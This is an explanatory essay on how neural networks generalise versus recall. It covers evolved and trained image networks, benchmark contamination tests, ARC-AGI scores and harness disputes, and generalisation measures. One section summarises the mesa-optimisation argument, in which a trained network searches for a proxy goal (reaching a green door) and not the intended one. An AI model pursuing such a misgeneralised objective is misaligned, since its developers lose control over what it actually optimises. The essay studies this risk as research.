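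A period of compression does not explain generalisation by itself. Saxe and colleagues tested an earlier version of the theory in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found that whether small networks compressed their representations depended largely on the activation function, and that these networks could generalise without compressing.

Conklin also describes a language model as interpolating from learned structure rather than retrieving exact memories. That may be accurate for most text, but the same model can also store particular works almost verbatim, as Llama 3.1 70B does with the first Harry Potter book.

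### Two skulls and the weight-changing test

Kumar and colleagues studied networks small enough to inspect completely. Each network draws a single picture, one pixel at a time. It takes a pixel's horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre, and outputs the pixel's colour. Plotting any one unit's output across all the pixels gives another picture, which shows what that unit contributes.

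The skull came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the parents of the next generation from 15 pictures at a time. An evolutionary program randomly changed the networks that generated the pictures, occasionally adding units and connections. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull network as an ordinary layered network that performs the same calculation. They then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same architecture but random initial weights, to copy the picture. After 100,000 steps, the two skulls looked the same.

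The units inside the two networks differ. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and only 24 units compute something that earlier layers have not. In the other network, the patterns are irregular for 12 layers, and the two sides become symmetric only at the output.

The weight-changing test checks whether this difference has consequences. The researchers varied one weight at a time and watched how the picture changed. For example, one program might draw a pair of eyes using a single radius, r, while another uses r₁ for the left eye and r₂ for the right. If all three numbers equal 5, the pictures are identical. Changing r to 6 enlarges both eyes, while changing r₁ to 6 enlarges only the left. The test can therefore detect whether the two sides share a mechanism, which comparing the original pictures cannot do.

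In the evolved skull network, one weight controlled how far the mouth opened and another made an eye wink. In an evolved apple network, one weight swung the stem from side to side. Changing weights in the skull network trained by gradient descent produced only meaningless distortions. The published examples show each network at its best, but the researchers also released the results for every weight.

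They describe the trained network as having a "fractured entangled representation". It is fractured because it splits one concept into separate pieces, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others. The evolved networks come close to a unified factored representation, in which each concept has one mechanism and independent features stay separate. A unified factored representation differs from the shortest description, because the shortest program that draws one skull might have no separate setting for the jaw, which never moves in that picture.

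The researchers also tested whether gradient descent might have found the same organisation but spread it across combinations of units. They plotted the main combinations and varied weights together in random directions. The evolved skull still changed in orderly ways, and the trained one still broke up. Using only ReLU units, the standard kind, didn't remove the fractures either.

### What else could explain the difference

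Training in the skull experiment did little to favour a unified internal model, because it covered all 65,536 pixels and left no unseen cases on which a shared mechanism could have predicted better. Similarly, when a network is trained on every sum modulo 97, a lookup table and a rule have the same loss. Kumar and colleagues suggest training one network on many skulls, which might force it to represent symmetry once, or might produce more fractures with a lower loss. They also analysed a butterfly and an apple, but each network drew only one picture. The October 2026 revision of the paper adds no new experiments.

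The histories of the two networks also differ in several ways. People chose the evolved skull's ancestors, and symmetry appeared in its lineage long before anything like a skull. The evolutionary program began with small networks and enlarged them. The target picture came from the evolved network, which guaranteed that a tidy solution existed but did not make it easier for gradient descent to find. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2011 experiment by Woolley and Stanley that separates some of these factors. When the same kind of evolutionary program had to reproduce a given Picbreeder image without human selection, it produced larger networks than the originals. This suggests that aiming directly at a fixed target matters more than the choice between evolution and gradient descent.

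Other researchers have since varied individual factors. In *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) replaced Picbreeder's visitors with AI models that can interpret images. The AI models' lineages of images changed in smaller steps than people's. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while an AI lineage reached its car through a car seat, a dashboard and a bonnet ornament. A skull evolved by the AI models responded more smoothly to weight changes than the gradient-descent skull, but its parts were not neatly separated. Open-ended selection may therefore help without being sufficient.

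A network's wiring also matters. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) kept the evolved network's sparse pattern of connections, randomised its other weights and trained it by gradient descent. Some of the units it learned were symmetric and partly reusable. Kumar and colleagues had found that gradient descent failed to reproduce the skull at all on the original evolved wiring, so the benefit of the wiring depends on how researchers set up the network.

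Do and colleagues also started from densely connected networks and repeatedly removed units that duplicated others in the same layer, retraining after each round. This cut one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. To score the result, they changed each weight slightly and asked an AI model whether the network's picture still showed a skull. Networks cut to the same size by three standard methods scored zero, so having few weights was not enough to score well. For each picture, the score peaked at a particular depth and fell in shallower and deeper networks.

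They also found that optimisers that reached a lower training loss produced higher scores, so the disorganisation may come partly from incomplete optimisation. But the score is a rough measure, because a weight that hardly affects the picture passes the test even if it controls nothing meaningful.

Sheppard and colleagues left the wiring alone and changed the training objective. They added a second network, an autoencoder, that tries to squeeze each unit's pattern of activity through a narrow bottleneck and then rebuild it. The main network minimises

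task loss + λ × rebuilding error

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the penalty favours them. The researchers rescaled every pattern to the same size first, so the main network could not lower the penalty by shrinking its activity. In one version, the autoencoder had to summarise a unit's output over the entire butterfly picture in just two numbers.

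The networks drew nearly the same butterfly with and without the penalty, but the penalty made their internal patterns much more regular. Because the penalty directly rewards this regularity, division modulo 97 was a more informative test. With both the penalty and weight decay, the median run learned the rule in about a twelfth of the training steps needed with weight decay alone. The penalty alone made learning more than 100 times faster than training without regularisation. Gradient descent can evidently reach more unified solutions in small networks when something other than the task loss favours them.

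### Separate procedures in large models

It is harder to establish whether large language models are fractured in the same way. Kumar and colleagues point out that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but failed on the same numbers of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right. Its training may have unified the procedures or covered more cases with separate ones, and we can't tell which from its answers alone. Such failures are therefore better evidence of fractures than later successes are of unity, though the GPT-3 test used only three trials for each question.

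Evidence from inside the models is mixed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at Anthropic traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated that the sum was around 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ended in 5. Only one number near 92 ends in 5, so the model answered 95. Children don't learn to add this way at school, and Kumar and colleagues cite it as an example of fragmented heuristics. However, the researchers also found the same last-digit mechanism in quite different text, such as a citation where the model had to work out the year of a journal volume. A model can therefore split addition into unusual pieces and still reuse them widely.

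### Whether compactness would favour learned search

An argument about AI safety uses the same premise about compactness. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues ask when training would produce a "mesa-optimiser", a network that itself searches for actions that achieve some objective. They argue that some tasks need complicated behaviour, while training tends to produce simple algorithms. A search procedure can be a short way to specify complicated behaviour, because the network works out each action as needed instead of storing them all.

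In a city with 4,000 intersections, storing the best next turn for each of the 16 million pairs of location and destination takes 32 million bits, at 2 bits per pair. A map listing each intersection's four neighbours takes about 192,000 bits, and a program that searches it for a route adds little. A learner that minimised description length would therefore store the map and the search program rather than the individual turns.

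Search also needs an objective, and the network's objective might differ from the one its developers intended. If the exit was always at a green door in training, a preference for compactness could select reaching the door as the objective instead of reaching the exit, just as it can select a shortcut. In a new maze where the green door is not at the exit, a capable search would then find an effective route to the door.

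The evidence on trained networks weakens the premise that training will find such a compact policy. A map and a search would have been ideal for the taxi transformers' task, but those trained on efficient routes didn't even learn a consistent map. Hubinger and colleagues anticipate part of this problem, noting that a learned search is likely only if local methods such as gradient descent can reach it. Search also takes many steps, whereas a transformer has a fixed number of layers for choosing each token, which favours stored heuristics.

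A network can learn to search without a general preference for compactness. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner and colleagues studied the network behind the chess program Leela, which can choose a strong move without external search. On difficult puzzles with a single best line of play, a probe recovered the network's best move two turns ahead with 92 per cent accuracy. Interfering with the activations for that future move disrupted the network's current choice more than interfering with other activations. Looking ahead helps win chess games, so training can reward it directly, whether or not it makes the network more compact. Language models that write out their reasoning are less constrained by their number of layers, because they can spread a search over thousands of tokens.

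## Tests that separate generalisation from recall

Researchers can look inside a small network for a representation of a map or a game board, but most claims about large language models rest on test scores. An ordinary test measures generalisation only if the learner has never seen the test examples. Nobody can be sure of that when the training data cover much of the internet, where benchmark questions appear in code repositories and their answers in papers and forums. The presence of test questions or answers in the training data is called contamination.

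Suppose a model saw 400 of a test's 1,000 questions during training. It answers 95 per cent of those from memory and solves 60 per cent of the rest, so it scores 74 per cent. A model that had seen none of the questions but could solve 74 per cent of them would get the same score.

One direct check for recall is whether the model can reproduce the test questions. Gan and colleagues describe a 2024 proposal to count a passage as memorised if a much shorter prompt makes the model produce it. If ten tokens are enough to elicit a 100-token question exactly, the question was almost certainly in the training data. Failing to find such a prompt does little to rule out recall, because a model can memorise an answer without being able to reproduce the question.

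### Rewriting the questions

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Hugh Zhang and colleagues, 2024), now mainly of historical interest, tested models' recall of GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school arithmetic problems. For the study, people wrote roughly 1,200 new problems, called GSM1k, that matched the originals in style and difficulty. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems. The gap tended to be larger for models that assigned a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K problems, as we would expect if they had memorised some of it. The leading models of the time showed little or no gap.

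*GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) turned 100 of the original problems into templates and filled them with new names and numbers. Most models did somewhat worse on the new versions. In a harder test, the researchers added a remark that didn't affect the answer. For example, one problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Accuracy fell by as much as 65 per cent, often because the models subtracted irrelevant numbers such as the five.

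A model that solves a problem with new numbers can't be recalling the answer, but it may be recalling the method. A model that has memorised "multiply the first number by the second, then subtract the third" will pass every renumbered version of that problem. Adding an irrelevant remark to the problem catches this kind of template, but it can also mislead a solver who reasonably assumes that every detail in an exam question matters.

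A gap between old and new questions also needs careful reading. Suppose a model gets 90 per cent of 1,000 original questions right and 82 per cent of 1,000 rewritten ones. The standard error of the gap is

√(0.90 × 0.10 / 1,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 1,000) = 0.0154

and 1.96 times this is about 3 percentage points. The gap is therefore 8 points, give or take 3, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But unequal difficulty could still produce all of it. Imagine that the model has seen none of the questions, and gets 95 per cent of easy questions and 55 per cent of hard ones right in both sets.

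| Set | Easy questions | Hard questions | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 875 | 125 | 90% |
| Rewritten | 675 | 325 | 82% |

The rewriting only has to make 200 questions harder to produce the full 8 points without any recall.

### How suddenly performance falls

In *Learned or Memorized?*, Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026) looked for recall by changing questions gradually. They tested eight open code-writing models, with 7 to 33 billion parameters, on 19 benchmarks. They paraphrased each problem description, or renamed the variables in each program, in increasingly strong steps that should not affect a person's answer. They asked the model three times at each step and recorded the largest drop in performance between neighbouring steps. A fall from 0.9 to 0.4 scores 0.1 if it is spread over five equal steps, and 0.5 if it all happens at one step. The method assumes that performance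 drops abruptly when a model has memorised the answers and declines gradually when it has learned the skill.

The model StarCoder's score of about 0.8 on APPS, a collection of programming problems, was among the highest. StarCoder's training data had included APPS, so the method detected a known case of exposure. But the training data had also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and StarCoder's score there did not stand out.

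Two benchmarks that researchers had suspected of leaking into training data showed weaker signs of memorisation. Scores on Defects4J, a set of real bugs in Java programs, were between 0.2 and 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tasks. Scores on CVEFixes, a set of security flaws and their fixes, were below 0.1. Djiré and colleagues suggest that the models had learned general patterns in these cases, but also that seeing very many copies of an item may instead teach a model to tolerate small changes to it, so that it still fails suddenly, but only after larger changes.

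A model can also get a low score simply by giving the same wrong answer to every version. A high score may mean that the model lacks the knowledge to handle the altered version, whether or not it memorised the original. The method is therefore most useful for finding combinations of model and benchmark to investigate further.

### New questions and withheld combinations

A model cannot have trained on a question written after its training data were collected. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, the programmer Horace He reported that it solved ten out of ten easy problems that the competition site Codeforces had published before 2021, and none of ten recent ones. If the date made no difference, a split that lopsided would occur about once in 92,000 tries. Luck is therefore a very unlikely explanation, but the recent problems might have been harder. New questions can also reuse old ideas, and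 they can no longer test generalisation in this way once a model has trained on them.

Researchers who train their own network choose all of its training data, so they can withhold every example of some combination. In *Generalization without Systematicity* (2018), Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni trained networks to turn commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions. When they split the commands at random into training and test sets, the best networks got over 99 per cent of the test commands right. They then trained networks on "jump" by itself and on many combinations with other verbs. These networks got only about 1 per cent of the combinations with "jump" right, although a single rule for "twice" would have covered every verb.

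The random split had hidden this failure because each test command closely resembled some training commands. But in 2023, Lake and Baroni trained a transformer on a long series of small tasks in which the meanings of words kept changing, and it then handled the withheld combinations almost perfectly. The improvement came from variety in the training tasks, as it did for the taxi transformers trained on random walks.

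Testing a network on a combination withheld from training requires full knowledge of the training data, so researchers mostly use this design on small networks and artificial languages. It also tests only the withheld combination. A network that correctly handles the command "jump twice" may still fail on commands longer than any in training.

### Problems nobody had solved

Open mathematical problems have no published answers to recall, and AI had solved several by late 2026. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) mentions two more proofs, one of the Riemann hypothesis by Levent Alpöge working with Claude and one by OpenAI about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion.

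No stored answer can explain these proofs, though stored methods may have helped. A model that has read most of published mathematics can take a lemma from one field and use it in another, as mathematicians do. Combining known methods to settle an unsolved problem is generalisation by any useful definition. It is harder to say how far the models generalised, because nobody can measure how different a new proof is from the nearest old one.

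The proofs also don't show how often the model succeeds. It may have solved three problems out of ten or three out of 10,000, and failed attempts rarely make the news. A model that succeeds on one kind of unfamiliar problem may fail on another. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78 per cent on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that ordinary people can solve.

### Skill relative to experience

Those games belong to a series of tests that grew out of a 2019 paper by the AI researcher François Chollet, *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill alone is a poor measure of intelligence because developers can buy it with more training data or more built-in knowledge. The proposed alternative is to measure how efficiently a system acquires new skills. For a system that reaches a required level of skill on one task, a simplified version of the formula is

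efficiency = generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks. Each term is a fraction of the length of the shortest program that solves the task:

- Generalisation difficulty is the fraction still missing after someone supplies the shortest program that handles the training examples.
- Prior knowledge is the fraction that the system contains at the start.
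- Experience is the relevant new information that the system receives while learning. It can exceed 1 if the system has to see the same information repeatedly.

Suppose two systems learn a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.4, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. An ordinary test would give them the same score, but their efficiency differs. The first needs experience of 0.8, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.4. The second learns little from each example and needs experience of 3.8, so its efficiency is 0.4/(0.2 + 3.8) = 0.1.

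These quantities depend on Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly. Chollet's test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI), is designed to hold them roughly constant. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes the format. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, usually about three, with a rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, with two attempts. The tasks need only knowledge that children have by about age four, such as what an object is. Every task has a different rule, and official scores come from tasks that the organisers keep private.

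ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, uses the same format, but its rules take more steps to apply. People need about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 for the first version. The winning competition entry in 2025 scored 24 per cent on the private tasks and cost $0.20 per task. A year later, according to Faisal, four teams passed 85 per cent and the winner reached 91.25 per cent.

### Learning a game without instructions

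The third version replaces grids with small turn-based games. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) explains that the player receives no rules and no stated goal, and has to discover both by acting. The score for each level compares the number of actions with a human baseline:

level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

up to a cap slightly above the human level. If the baseline is 10 actions, an AI system that takes 20 scores 25 per cent, and one that takes 100 scores 1 per cent. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, their weights are 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15, so a player who matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40 per cent.

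When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent on the games used to test commercial models. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent. Nearly all of the difference between these two scores came from the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its notes. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long histories. The table adds the December results that Faisal reports.

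| Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider's adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

GPT-6 Astra's two runs cost about $26,000 and $19,000, or roughly $475 and $340 for each of the 55 games. More reasoning made the standard run cheaper. At medium effort the model scored 38.6 per cent and took more actions to solve the games, which raised the cost to $48,000. The model used fewer actions than the median tested person on 96 per cent of levels.

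### What the ARC scores leave open

Private tasks rule out recall of the exact answers, but not extensive practice on similar tasks. Developers can have a model invent grid puzzles, check its own solutions and train on the successful ones, perhaps millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* reports one sign that models had learned the format of the earlier tests. The prompts for a Gemini 3 model contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC, yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, the colours ARC uses for those numbers.

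The newer score counts actions in the game but not earlier training. A model trained on thousands of similar games would appear to learn quickly despite its enormous total experience. The foundation tries to limit this by making the private games unlike the public ones. Still, experience in Chollet's formula includes relevant training as well as play, and nobody outside the companies knows how much of that training their models had.

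Small networks trained from scratch give a cleaner measure of data efficiency. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer trained for an hour and a half on ARC puzzles alone. The model scored 44 per cent on public ARC-AGI-1 tasks and 7 per cent on ARC-AGI-2. CompressARC is smaller still, with 76,000 parameters. It trains from scratch on each puzzle, using no other data, and minimises description length instead of prediction error alone. Chollet and colleagues report that it solved 20 per cent of an ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set and 4 per cent of ARC-AGI-2. An explicit preference for short descriptions can therefore produce some generalisation from about three examples, though far less than people manage.

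The choice of harness has caused the most public dispute. In July, OpenAI objected that the official settings discarded the model's reasoning between moves. It said that retaining this reasoning and condensing long histories tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score. The foundation had argued that a general system should not need special help with new tasks. In the foundation's own trial, a specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on one game but left it at 0 on another. Letting a model keep its own reasoning seems fairer than supplying strategies for particular games, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago.

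Results on the 25 public games deserve little weight. The foundation published a program that scores 100 per cent on them by replaying recorded human moves, which is pure recall. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reached 95 to 99 per cent on these games without changing any model's weights. They reran low-scoring games with a different model or setting and kept the better result, which raises the average even if the second model or setting is no better than the first.

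Researchers also disagree about which ability the games test. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, rather than planning, determines the scores. Its agent cleared 143 of 183 public levels in one run, and on those it typically needed 23 per cent fewer actions than the human baseline, so poor planning was evidently not its main weakness. The foundation had concluded that perception was not the obstacle, because a model given the same input could succeed with the right harness. Each explanation could be correct for different games.

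*Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) points out that an agent may eventually win by continuing to search rather than by revising its beliefs in response to evidence. Squaring the efficiency penalises blind search in the game but not search in the model's reasoning, because only moves count as actions. A test of belief revision could change a rule halfway through a game and measure how many moves the agent makes before it stops relying on the old one.

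The successful systems build compact models of the games, often in writing. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra expressed the mechanics as logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes agents that record confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, and learn about each new game only through these files and the text in their context. The agents scored 75.56 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. A written rule that predicts a game is a short description of it, but the agent produces the rule while playing, so the rule is weak evidence that training has put a compact model of anything similar into the weights.

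### Measures that need no test questions

Contamination would matter less if we could predict generalisation from the trained network itself. Two popular candidate predictors are the norm of the weights and flatness, which is how little the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 image networks. Some flatness measures were fairly good at predicting which networks would generalise better. Many norm-based measures did badly, and some tended to predict worse generalisation for the networks that generalised better. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite and colleagues, 2020) found that even measures that worked well on average failed completely for some changes to the training settings.

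A basic weakness of weight norm and sharpness as tests is that both can change while the network's behaviour stays the same. Suppose a network has one ReLU unit, with incoming and outgoing weights of 1. Multiplying the incoming weight by 10 and dividing the outgoing weight by 10 leaves the output unchanged for every input, but raises the squared norm from 2 to about 100. With squared error on one example whose input and target are both 1, the maximum curvature of the loss, a measure of sharpness, rises from 4 to about 200. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh et al., 2017) uses this kind of rescaling to show that sharp solutions can generalise as well as flat ones.

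Flatness can be a misleading sign of generalisation even when the measure is corrected for rescaling. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Andriushchenko and colleagues tested corrected measures on modern networks, including transformers. Flatness often reflected the learning rate more than generalisation, and in several cases the flatter networks did worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. These measures are safer for following one network through training than for ranking networks trained in different ways.

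Compression-based scores have a firmer theoretical basis, because short descriptions give generalisation bounds. Prequential coding also has a built-in test, since it scores each example before the network trains on it. The total code length is therefore shorter for a network that predicts new data well after few examples. Finzi and colleagues estimate how much structure the network has absorbed by subtracting the final loss from the loss at each step and adding up the differences. The table shows two networks learning from the same source.

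| Network | Loss on four successive examples (bits) | Total above the final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fast learner | 6, 3, 2, 2 | 4 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 5 |
| Slow learner | 6, 5, 3, 2 | 4 + 3 + 1 + 0 = 8 |

Both learners end with the same loss, but the slower one appears to have absorbed more. On its own, the estimate can therefore be higher just because learning was inefficient. Finzi and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing the model size and training settings that give the shortest total code for a given amount of computation.

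They call the structural part of that code epiplexity. It is low for random digits, which contain nothing to learn, and for a repeating pattern, which contains very little. The prequential estimate is only a heuristic, because subtracting one upper bound from another does not give an upper bound on the difference. Requential coding, which describes a model through training examples generated by a teacher, avoids this problem but takes 2 to 10 times as long. Its estimates are usually several times smaller, though the two methods rank datasets similarly.

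In experiments, models trained on datasets with higher epiplexity tended to generalise better to unfamiliar tasks, which may help explain why training on text transfers more widely than training on images. But epiplexity measures the amount of structure in the data regardless of what that structure is useful for. A model could learn millions of bits about chess without getting any better at French. Epiplexity is therefore more useful for choosing training data than for showing that a model has a particular skill, and neither it nor flatness can show whether a model has seen a given exam question.

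### Designing a metric

A metric for generalisation is easiest to interpret if researchers settle four matters before they test the model.

1. **Name the shift.** The test should state what differs from training, such as new numbers, new combinations, longer inputs or an unfamiliar kind of task. It should also specify which answers a stored table, a stored method and a general rule would each give. If all three would give the same answers, the test cannot separate them.

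2. **Control exposure.** The strongest control is to train the model on known data. Otherwise, researchers can use private questions or questions written after the training data were collected, and ask developers whether they trained on imitations of the test. A model known to have seen the questions is a useful check, because a method that fails to detect recall there is unlikely to detect it elsewhere.

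3. **Control difficulty.** People or models that have seen neither version should take both. In the earlier example, the tested model fell from 90 to 82 per cent. Suppose a comparison model of similar ability, with no exposure to either set, falls from 85 to 80. Five of the eight points then probably reflect difficulty, which leaves three for recall. If the errors in the four scores are independent, the uncertainty is now about 4.5 points either way, so the data are compatible with no recall at all. Cutting the uncertainty to 1.5 points would take about nine times as many questions.

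4. **Report uncertainty and settings.** Pairing each original question with its own rewritten version often gives a more precise result. Suppose that, of 1,000 pairs, the model gets 100 right only in the original version and 20 right only in the rewritten one. The gap is still 8 points, but the uncertainty falls from about 3 points to about 2. Researchers should also report the harness, the cost, the number of attempts and any runs they discarded, since at maximum reasoning effort a change of harness alone moved GPT-6 Astra's score from 62.7 to 98.6 per cent.
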